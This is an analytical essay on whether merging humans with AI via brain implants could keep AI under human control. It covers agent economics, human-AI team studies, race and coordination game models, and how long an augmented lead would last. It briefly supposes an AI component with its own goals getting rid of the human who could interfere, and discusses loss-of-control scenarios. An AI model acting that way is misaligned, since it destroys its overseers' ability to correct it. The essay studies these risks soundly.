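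In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) identifies a more important gap. All the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that a good interface could tap. Nobody knows how fast it might be, but Jiang doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster than behavior, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain speed. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, but their rhythms have barely changed.

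Jiang therefore expects extra electrodes to bring real gains at first and then diminishing returns, as the limit becomes how quickly a person can form and confirm a goal. Confirmation matters because a sensitive implant would pick up words the person considered and rejected along with the words they meant. Predicting what the person wants, as autocomplete does, can reduce how much they have to confirm. An AI could save more time by acting on the signals without waiting for confirmation, but it would then be acting on its guesses about what the person wants, which any outside AI could also do.

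Another way around the limit is to enlarge the human part instead of the connection. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) argues that a brain can hand some of its processing to a machine, but that the pair's capacity still depends on how much of the information passing between them the brain can manage. The paper's alternative is to add an organoid, a small piece of lab-grown brain tissue, so that the biological side grows too. The extra tissue might let someone handle more at once, but it would presumably still run at the speed of neurons, so it might not shorten the 2 hours of thinking by much.

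### From adviser to agent

A company can remove its humans one step at a time, with a sensible reason for each step, without ever deciding to remove them all. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which predates ChatGPT, gives the best account of why this happens.

The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that developers could build powerful AI as a tool. A tool AI works out which action would best serve a goal and shows it to the user, whereas an agent also takes the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

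A merged human who stays in charge is in a similar position to the driver. The AI component makes suggestions and the person decides, though the connection between them is much faster than the driver's connection to a phone on the dashboard. Branwen's arguments against relying on tools are therefore also relevant to merging.

Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If a human accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast, which is crippling in a business where microseconds matter. So trading firms keep people out of the loop and accept that people may be slow to find the problem when something goes wrong. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Losses like that are a reason to want a human in the loop, but a firm with slower decisions would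 have been losing money every day.

The same pressure exists outside finance. Branwen describes the US Air Force struggling to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, while the pace of operations slowly reduced human control to a formality. Customers also mostly want results. Someone using Google Maps wants to arrive, not to get excellent directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly observes that AI companies are now trying to make their systems act like agents because it makes business sense and users want it.

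Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question, and when to look something up or run an experiment. It can also behave exactly like a tool by taking no actions, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than one.

This part of the argument seems weaker to me, at least against merging. Much of a modern AI's ability comes from training it to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no acting in the world. A merged human could also let the AI component choose its own data and thinking time without asking first, so the person would slow down only the choices they insist on making. The economic argument is enough to support premise 3, because it explains why somebody would want those choices made without a person.

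Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the move to agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there". That seems right, though it leaves open whether governments or developers could resist the pressure for long enough. A developer who held back would also have to worry about rivals who went ahead.

### Whether a person improves a capable AI

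So far the argument has been about speed, but a slow human would still be worth having if they improved the results. There is a fair amount of research on whether humans do, but all of it concerns people who use AI as a tool. Nobody has merged with an AI, so this research is only indirect evidence about merged humans.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, it uses Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

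On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made results worse where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows both effects with the same design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate, so the AI would have done better alone. At identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

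The review also found that people did much better with AI than without it, by 0.64 on average and by 0.74 where the AI was the stronger partner. In those cases, the pair did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. If merging followed the same pattern, developers would still have good reason to build AI without a human inside, even though individuals would gain from merging.

How much of this would carry over to merged humans is uncertain. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is a crude way to combine two minds. A merged human might have a much better sense of when the AI was right. But people working with AI did no better in the experiments that gave them its confidence level or an explanation of its answer, which are simple steps in that direction. Combining people and AI produced a small gain instead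 of a loss on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, but there were too few of these tasks to be sure the gain was real. The review also left out tasks that a person or an AI couldn't attempt alone. The AI in these experiments is several years old, and better AI would move more tasks into the group where the person makes the results worse, unless people get better at using it.

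Chess went through this sequence. Branwen traces how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", in which each team combines humans and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters relied mostly on the computer but still improved its play a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People ended up mostly preparing opening moves before the game.

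Chess is unusually favorable to computers because its rules are fixed and the result is never in doubt. Medicine is messier, and a newer study found that people still help there. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made on over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups containing both were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone. People and AI tend to make different mistakes, so combining their answers cancels out some of the errors.

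This result doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, since most of their experiments gave one person the last word, whereas a group can weigh several opinions. It shows that a person can improve an AI's answers without being better than the AI, as long as the person makes different mistakes. That is a good reason to keep humans involved but a weak one for merging them with the AI, because the two might start making the same mistakes if they really came to think as one agent. A hospital can also get the benefit without implants by comparing answers from a few doctors and a few AI models.

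### Automating part of the work

A developer may still need people for much of what it does. Suppose that AI agents can finish a quarter of a company's research tasks unaided, that people have to do the rest from scratch, and that all the tasks are the same length. Even infinitely fast agents would then make the work only about 1.3 times as fast. If the agents could finish half of the tasks, the work would go twice as fast. Humans would be the bottleneck in both cases, but the company couldn't drop them without leaving at least half of the tasks unfinished.

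At a company like that, a merged researcher might well outperform an unmerged AI. How long that advantage lasted would depend on how fast AI improved compared with implants.

But premise 3 can hold even if AI is worse than people at most things. If the agents were good at watching over long experiments but bad at designing them, the company could have agents watch the experiments and researchers design them. Those agents would be unmerged AI, and the company would have a reason to build them however good its researchers' implants were.

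## The alignment and coordination problems that merged humans would face

As long as somebody builds autonomous AI, merged humans have to live alongside it. They face both the original alignment problem and a coordination problem. Merging doesn't create the coordination problem, since developers already face both problems today. What matters is whether merging would make either of them easier.

### Someone else's AI

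An AI's tendencies depend on how its developer trained it. A brain-computer interface connects one person to one machine and doesn't change how another company trains its system. Suppose an engineer merges with her own AI while a rival firm trains an unmerged one. She can publish research that the rival might read, argue with its managers, campaign for a law, or try to sabotage its computers, but an unmerged engineer could do the same. Merging might make her better at these things, but it gives her no new way to change what the rival's AI does.

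Merging also depends on alignment. niplav argues that an AI component with goals of its own would have a reason to get rid of the person who could interfere with them, so merging helps only if the component is already aligned. Anyone who assumes that merged people will stay in charge of their AI is therefore assuming a solution to at least part of the alignment problem.

If merged humans manage to align their AI components, whether that helps anyone else depends on how they did it. If developers trained the component to reliably do what its owner wants, the same training might work on an AI with no human inside. But if the component is safe only because a person takes part in its decisions and stops the bad ones, the method won't transfer to an unmerged AI, which has no such person. Merging could then work for the people who do it and still leave outside developers with nothing they could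 use.

### What could carry over

An alignment method is the most valuable thing that merged researchers could give outside developers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that if one state discovers and shares such a method, others are likely to adopt it. This is plausible, since hardly any developer wants to lose control of its own AI. The benefits of one good research group's work could therefore reach everybody, as could the harm from one careless developer.

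Some safety methods also improve a company's product, so nobody has to press the company to use them. One example is training from human feedback, in which people's judgments of an AI's answers guide its training. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist describes this method as alignment progress that was key to building the early AI assistants (Pachocki, 2026).

The same overlap makes rivals reluctant to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper, warns that cooperation on safety could advance a rival's strategic capabilities. A government might therefore withhold a method that makes AI both safer and more useful. It would have less reason to hide a method that makes AI safer but slower, though developers would also have less reason to use it. The ideal method would have almost no drawbacks for its users and give them no new capabilities,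 but such a method may not exist. Whether merged researchers would find any method in time is a separate question, addressed under the reply that augmented humans could stay ahead of autonomous AI.

### Solved or unsolved, coordinated or not

Say that alignment is solved when somebody knows a method that reliably makes an AI pursue what its builders intend. Say that developers coordinate when all those able to build dangerous AI use the method, or hold back until there is one. That gives four cases:

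| | Developers coordinate | Developers don't coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment solved** | All of them use the method | Some of them skip the method |
| **Alignment unsolved** | They wait for a method | They build without one |

If alignment is solved and developers coordinate, the risk of an AI escaping control is about as low as it can get, but it might not stay that low. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, criticizes the usual treatment of alignment as a property of individual systems, because individually aligned systems can still do harm together, for example by competing. He also argues that what people want changes over time, partly because of AI, so developers would have to keep working on alignment.

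If alignment is solved but developers don't coordinate, an alignment method protects people only from the AI built with it. A developer might skip the method because it is slow or expensive, because it distrusts the inventors, or because it thinks its own AI is already safe. In the earlier example, twenty developers each have a 2% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, so there is a 33% chance that at least one does. Suppose a new method cuts each user's chance to 0.1%. If all twenty use it, the yearly risk falls to 2%. If two refuse, the risk is nearly 6%, and those two account for most of it. Eighteen developers adopting the method would greatly reduce the risk, but a merged researcher who had solved alignment would still need to persuade the last two. And as Seth Herd argued in his essay, people whose AI obeys them perfectly could still use it to attack each other.

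If developers coordinate but alignment is unsolved, they only gain time. Suppose they all stop, and their agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year. It then has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. The pause would probably last long enough if researchers needed five years to solve alignment, but almost certainly not if they needed fifty. Stopping also might not remove the danger immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that AI already too capable for existing safety measures keeps creating risk during a pause until safety catches up.

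The remaining case, with no method and no coordination, describes the present fairly well. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and called on governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Merging would change which of these cases the world is in only if merged people found an alignment method or made it easier for developers to hold back.

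### An old coordination problem

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. The petition, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the world may need "the option to buy time" and that competitive pressure discourages anyone from slowing down unilaterally. The petition and the competitive pressure it describes are unrelated to brain implants.

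Fudenberg and Koh report that by September, Altman and Musk had both voiced support for slowing frontier AI development. So the two best-known advocates of merging now support a form of coordination that would be useful whether or not anyone merges.

Merging could add some complications. An agreement would have to define which merged systems it allows, and a system in which the person decides very little and the AI does the rest would be a hard case. Merging might also enable more people to build dangerous AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that anything that makes humanity better at solving problems also makes dangerous technology easier to develop. But these complications would change a problem that developers already have.

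### A game with two builders

A simple game-theory model shows when developers would hold back out of self-interest, and where merging could make a difference. Suppose two sides each choose whether to keep to merged systems or build unmerged AI. If both keep to merged systems, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds unmerged AI, it gets 4 because its AI gives it an edge, and the other gets 1. If both build unmerged AI, neither gains an edge, and each gets 2.

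Building is also dangerous. Each side that builds has a chance *r* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with 0. One side's average payoffs are then:

| | Other side holds back | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 1 − *r* |
| **Build** | 4(1 − *r*) | 2(1 − *r*)^2 |

If the other side holds back, holding back is better when 3 > 4(1 − *r*), which means *r* is above 25%. If the other side builds, holding back is better when 1 − *r* > 2(1 − *r*)^2. Dividing both sides by 1 − *r* gives 1 > 2(1 − *r*), which means *r* is above 50%.

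When *r* is below 25%, each side does better by building, whether or not the other does, so both build in a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is 20%, each side gets an average of 1.28 instead of the 3 it would get if neither built, and the chance of a catastrophe is 36%. Both sides can see this and still build, because a side that held back alone would get only 0.8.

Between 25% and 50%, each side does best by doing whatever the other does, so joint restraint and joint building are both stable. At 30%, a side that breaks joint restraint lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2.8. But if the other side is already building, it gets 0.98 by building too and only 0.7 by holding back. Even selfish sides can both hold back, but each needs a good reason to expect the other to do so.

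Above 50%, both hold back, even without an agreement.

The payoffs are invented, but more realistic models have a similar structure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continually adjust how fast they develop AI while safety advances at a steady rate. AI that gets ahead of safety could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. At intermediate risk, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable. At high risk, racing is no longer stable.

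Their model also connects the alignment and coordination problems. Faster progress on safety makes a safe pace easier to sustain, because firms that keep to it give up less growth. In the version where the risk is the same however far AI gets ahead, raising the speed of safety progress from 50% to 80% of the top speed of AI development would cut both risk thresholds by 60%. Merged researchers who were good at alignment could therefore help with coordination before they had solved alignment. But this might not be enough, because in another version, where the risk grows steadily with AI's lead over safety, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as AI possibly could.

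The comforting result above 50% depends heavily on the two risks being independent. Suppose instead that both sides' AI would have the same flaw, so that they fail together or not at all. When both build, each then gets 2(1 − *r*), which is more than the 1 − *r* it would get by holding back. Joint building is therefore stable unless disaster is certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which a player who waits doesn't reduce the chance of a global catastrophe at all, and a worse catastrophe doesn't make anyone more reluctant to deploy.

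### Making restraint cheaper

Merging can help in this game by making it easier for companies to hold back from using unmerged AI. A company that uses only merged systems gives up whatever an unmerged AI would have added, and it gives up less when merged systems are better.

Suppose that better merged systems raise the payoff of joint restraint from 3 to 3.6 and change nothing else. Restraint is now stable when 3.6 is greater than 4(1 − *r*), so the threshold falls from 25% to 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys of experts to put the chance that a race to superintelligence ends in catastrophe at about 15%. That figure is rough, but if *r* were 15%, better merged systems would make it possible for both sides to hold back when they would otherwise be bound to build.

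This seems to be the best argument for merging as a contribution to AI safety, because merged humans would only have to be productive enough to make a world without unmerged AI attractive for business. They wouldn't have to defeat anyone or outthink a superintelligence.

That outcome is not guaranteed, however, because joint building is also still stable at 15%. Each side would therefore need some assurance about what the other would do. Better merged systems can reduce the temptation to build, but they can't provide that assurance.

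The gain also depends on whether merging raises the payoff of joint restraint proportionally more than the payoff of building alone. Restraint is stable when *r* is above 1 minus the payoff of joint restraint divided by the payoff of building alone. If merged engineers are 20% more productive at everything, including building unmerged AI, the two payoffs might rise to 3.6 and 4.8, which puts the threshold back at 25%. Faster machines would raise the threshold further, because an AI that doesn't have to wait for a human gains more from them than a merged system does. If the payoff of building alone rose to 6, restraint would be stable only when *r* was above 40%. So better merged systems might make restraint easier to sustain for a few years and then harder than before.

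Merging could also help if it protected people who held back while others built. If it raised the payoff of the side left behind from 1 to 1.5, joint building would stop being stable at 25% instead of 50%. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

So far the two sides have been equals, but merging could put one ahead. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for a situation in which the leader is worried enough about catastrophe to pause, and the side that is behind takes the opportunity to race. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If merging gave its users a big lead, the developers left behind might become more reckless, and merged humans would need those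 developers' cooperation most.

### When developers disagree about the risk

Developers act on their own estimates of *r*, which may differ widely. Under the original payoffs, if one side puts *r* at 30% and the other at 15%, the optimist builds regardless. The cautious side would prefer joint restraint, but it builds too because it knows the optimist will. If the cautious side is right about the risk, the chance of a catastrophe is 51%. With a payoff of 3.6 for joint restraint, both estimates would be above the 10% threshold and restraint would be possible again, but an optimist who put *r* at 5% would still build.

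As the number of developers grows, it becomes more likely that at least one is too optimistic, even if nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who each have the power to do something that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the action would do good or harm. A harmful action still happens if just one person wrongly thinks it would do good. The chance that at least one person makes that mistake grows with the number of people, by the same formula as the chance that at least one developer loses control.

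In their example, the action is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error in people's estimates of its value. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking it is a good idea, and with four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Everyone in the example is well-intentioned, so it weakens the hope that merged humans would be safe if they meant well.

Merging might help if it improved people's judgment. Halving the typical error would cut each person's chance of a mistake to about 2%, and the chance that at least one of the four goes ahead to about 9%. But if only two of the four merged, that chance would still be 32%, nearly all of it from the two whose judgment hadn't improved.

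Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. They can talk to the others, defer to them, or demand stronger evidence than usual before acting. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't support the principle. That is a fair objection to making conformity a general rule, since people who ignored a consensus have done plenty of good. It is less persuasive for mistakes that could kill everyone, because the historical record can't include a mistake that nobody survived.

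### More teams and more secrecy

A larger number of developers also affects how carefully each one works. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which *n* teams are building AI and the first to finish wins. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the other teams, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

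Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which it does one time in *n*. It stops cutting when the two effects balance, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of a disaster is therefore

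1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

When *μ* = 1, the largest possible gap in capability matters as much as the gap between full precautions and none. With maximum enmity, the chance of a disaster is then 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 60% for five.

This gives some support to Altman's hope that a merge would put everyone on a single team. If merged people cared less about which of them got there first, enmity (*e*) would fall, and if their companies joined forces, the number of teams (*n*) would fall too. But an outside developer who stayed out of the merge would still be racing, and might feel more enmity toward a group it had refused to join.

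More information can increase the danger in this model. With two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. The model assumes that everyone is already racing, so this result gives only limited support for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which makes agreements harder to reach.

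Secrecy mostly hurts developers who are trying to hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide new AI until they deploy it. The longer a firm can hide its AI, the bigger the lead it can build by cheating before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can therefore sustain a safe pace only if the hidden period is short enough.

In the two-player game, a fairly small suspicion of secret building can end joint restraint. Suppose that *r* is 15% and that better merged systems have raised the payoff of joint restraint to 3.6. A side then gains 0.2 by holding back if the other does too, but loses about 0.6 if the other is secretly building. It will therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance of secret building is below about 25%. Merging could make that suspicion hard to dispel, because a company could show inspectors its merged employees while most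 of its AI ran without them.

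## The reply that augmented humans could stay ahead of autonomous AI

One answer to the objection is that augmented humans would be clever enough to deal with whatever outside developers build, either by staying more capable than any unmerged AI or by solving alignment before anyone builds a dangerous one.

Augmented humans would have to stay ahead of AI for as long as people keep improving it, because a five-year lead offers no protection once it ends. Solving alignment only has to succeed once, though developers would then have to use the solution. Musk's talk of keeping up with AI suggests staying ahead, which is a much weaker hope than solving alignment.

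### How long a lead lasts

niplav's main reason for doubting brain-computer interfaces as a safety measure is that they seem to offer an advantage only "by a constant factor", which improvements in AI would eventually cancel out.

It's easy to work out how long that takes. Suppose augmentation multiplies a person's ability by *k*, once. AI starts level with ordinary people, and its ability doubles every *D* months, so after *t* months it is 2^(*t*/*D*) times as able as an ordinary person. It catches up with the augmented person when 2^(*t*/*D*) = *k*, which means the lead lasts

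*D* × log₂(*k*) months.

Here log₂(*k*) is the number of doublings needed to reach *k*. A fourfold gain equals two doublings, so it lasts 12 months if AI doubles every 6 months, and 6 months if AI doubles every 3.

| Gain from augmentation | AI doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 12 months | 28 months |
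| 16 times | 12 months | 24 months | 56 months |
| 1,024 times | 30 months | 60 months | 140 months |

Doubling the gain in human ability extends the lead by only the time AI takes to double its own. To stay ahead for ten years, people would need to become about a million times more able if AI's ability doubled every 6 months, and about a trillion times more able if it doubled every 3 months.

A defender of merging could dispute two of the formula's assumptions. The first is that ability can be four times greater, which makes sense for speed but is hard to define for intelligence. The second is that AI keeps doubling. If AI progress stalled, even a twofold advantage might last indefinitely, and niplav accepts that people disagree about whether rapid gains are feasible.

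The augmentation could also improve over time. If it doubled people's ability every *B* months after the initial gain, the lead would last log₂(*k*) / (1/*D* − 1/*B*) months. Urban's explainer on Neuralink reports that the number of neurons scientists can record at once, one measure of progress in the field, has doubled about every 7.4 years. If people's ability doubled at that rate too, which is a generous assumption, and AI's ability doubled every 6 months, a fourfold lead would last 13 months instead of 12. Upgrades would extend the lead substantially only if they came nearly as fast as improvements in AI.

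*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It assumes that AI ability grows exponentially, and that the thinking that determines whether a person has really consented to something must happen in that person's brain. The attached machine can then keep growing, but its owner can only really approve a limited amount of what it does, so AI eventually overtakes anyone who relies on an implant alone. Adding lab-grown brain tissue would raise that limit, at a growing risk to the person's sense of who they are. The paper derives these results from its assumptions and has no data on real implants or organoids. But the assumption about consent seems reasonable for people who are supposed to remain in charge.

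### What the human part adds

One objection is that merged humans need not fall behind autonomous AI, because the AI inside them gets better too. When the best AI doubles in ability, they can install it.

Augmented humans might not stay ahead, because an outside developer can run the same AI without the person. The merged human's advantage is then only what the human part adds. Suppose a person and an AI can each do one unit of work a day, so that together they do twice as much as the AI alone. After the AI's output doubles three times, the AI does eight units and the pair does nine, a lead of 12.5%. After five doublings, the lead is about 3%. If the AI's output doubles every six months, that takes two and a half years, ignoring any time the AI spends waiting for the person.

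Shulman predicted that enhancement would let people keep up with AI for a few weeks or months at most. He argued that AI research would improve the machine half while the brain stayed much the same, so the human-AI cyborg would become "basically" an AI system. The cyborg could remain extremely capable, but so could the AI system without the human.

Merged humans might also have better AI than anyone else, which would put them ahead. But a company with the best AI would have the same lead even if its staff used that AI through keyboards.

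The person's contribution could last longer if it multiplied the AI's work. For example, a researcher's choice of experiments might make every hour of the AI's work 50% more productive. The lead over an AI working alone would then stay at 50% however fast the AI became, as long as the researcher still improved on the AI's own choices. A lasting advantage therefore depends on whether human judgment keeps its value, and recent research has measured part of this.

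### One measured doubling time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results, using eight open-ended AI research tasks on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same in every run, so the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect its score.

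Each attempt can use one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who attempted the tasks under the same limits and with the same coding agent. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. If that expert needed 20 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

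This gives *k* a clear meaning, at least for one skill. A researcher with *k* = 4 could match the best expert in a quarter of the computing time. If AI were level with the experts, that advantage would last 6 months at the recent pace. But Opus 5.5 is already ahead of them by a factor of 2.3, so the augmented researcher would start with a lead of about 1.7 times (4/2.3), which would last a little over 2 months. Someone with a twofold gain would start behind.

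AI companies can also augment their AI, and they don't need surgery to do it. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think more between experiments, and its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38. They calculated that this was worth 1.4 months of progress, which is what the formula gives for *k* = 1.38 and *D* = 3. The improvement is uncertain and might be zero.

I am cautious about treating 3 months as the speed at which AI in general improves. In the same experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn found a doubling time of 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, when they compared final scores regardless of how much computing each model had used. At that rate, if augmented humans started level with AI and then made a fourfold gain, they would stay ahead for about 29 months. Models have rapidly become more efficient at reaching an expert's result, but they have been slower to go beyond it.

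The tasks are also tidier than most research. They provide a quick and reliable score, and they don't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to judge their own progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. If it's real, messier research would set AI back by about one doubling, or 3 months at the recent pace.

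The models also didn't come up with anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions, and it found none with a major component absent from the existing literature. It found none among the human solutions either, so this is a poor argument for keeping a human involved. The transcripts contain better arguments. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

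A merged researcher could combine that sort of caution with the AI's speed. We don't know whether such a researcher would beat the AI alone, because the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. And a developer could train an AI to have good habits like checking for chance variation.

### What implants can do now

Whether augmented humans could stay ahead of autonomous AI depends most on the *k* that an implant gives a healthy person, and nobody has shown that this *k* is greater than 1.

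Very few people have implanted brain-computer interfaces. In 2025, when Neuralink had seven participants, The Debrief reported that fewer than 100 people worldwide had one. Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by November.

In November the US Food and Drug Administration also let the company begin its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test that could support an application to sell the device. The trial is for people with ALS, which gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run a trial isn't approval of the implant, and that the company hasn't announced how many people will take part or when the trial will finish.

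The implant lets people who can't use their hands control a computer at about the speed of people who can. In the January figures that Tesla North reported, ordinary mouse use conveys 8 to 10 bits per second, and one participant had exceeded 10 with the implant. That is a huge gain for someone who is paralyzed, but a healthy person would get roughly what a mouse already gives them, so *k* is about 1 and the lead is about zero.

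Faster devices are coming. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second in preclinical tests, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. It says this rate is 10 to 20 times those in trials by Neuralink and BrainGate, an academic research project. But the tests measured how much information the device could collect, and a person who makes decisions at 10 bits per second wouldn't make them 20 times faster with a faster device.

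These trials aim to restore abilities lost to illness or injury. They don't test whether an implant can improve a healthy person's thinking, so they are no evidence that it can't. niplav lists some things an enhancing implant might do, such as looking up facts instantly, holding 11 items in mind instead of 7, and sending another person a complicated idea whole instead of explaining it. Any of these would be useful to a researcher. But even if going from 7 items to 11 raised someone's ability in proportion, the gain would be a factor of about 1.6, which AI doubling every 6 months would match in about 4 months.

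The two best-known companies both want to go beyond medicine. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore implants for elective cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has a consistent safety record. The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients* describes Musk's push to produce the devices in high volume. Merge Labs hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, which could make the technology less invasive and more attractive to healthy people. These enhancement products don't exist yet, and making more of today's implants would increase the number of users without increasing *k*.

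### Musk's condition

Musk's proposal to merge humans with AI depends on which technology arrives first. His condition in 2017 was that digital superintelligence shouldn't get too far along before a merged interface exists.

Musk's own forecasts now suggest that augmented humans won't stay ahead of autonomous AI. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, he guessed that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees trying to stay in charge of people. He also said that he couldn't see any way to stop "this incredible momentum".

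If he is right, implants that now match a computer mouse have about five years to match a superintelligence, and nobody can give them more time by slowing AI down. That would be extraordinarily fast progress for a device that has only just entered its pivotal trial. He may well be wrong about AI, and slower AI progress would give implants a better chance. But someone who believes both the 2017 condition and the 2026 forecast has little reason to expect merging to keep people in control.

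Musk seems to have moved on to other remedies. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, an article based on the interview, reports his suggestion that leading labs inspect each other's models before release, but doesn't mention brain implants.

### Solving alignment first

Augmented humans wouldn't need to stay ahead of autonomous AI permanently if they could solve alignment while they were still ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares make the most developed case that augmented humans might do this.

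Many AI researchers find alignment so hard that they hope to get AI to solve it for them. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people couldn't check whether its solution was safe. Smarter humans would be easier to trust because they would start with ordinary human emotions and motives. They also wouldn't have to be superintelligent themselves, only good enough to design a superintelligence they understood, instead of growing one through training and hoping for the best.

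A small group of geniuses might still try to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares take this risk seriously, but think it is manageable if the members are visibly altruistic, are enhanced slowly and have a well-designed institution to work in. They worry more that the project could take decades, so they want a halt to the development of superintelligence first. Those who want augmented humans to govern AI development would need to explain how anyone would enforce that halt.

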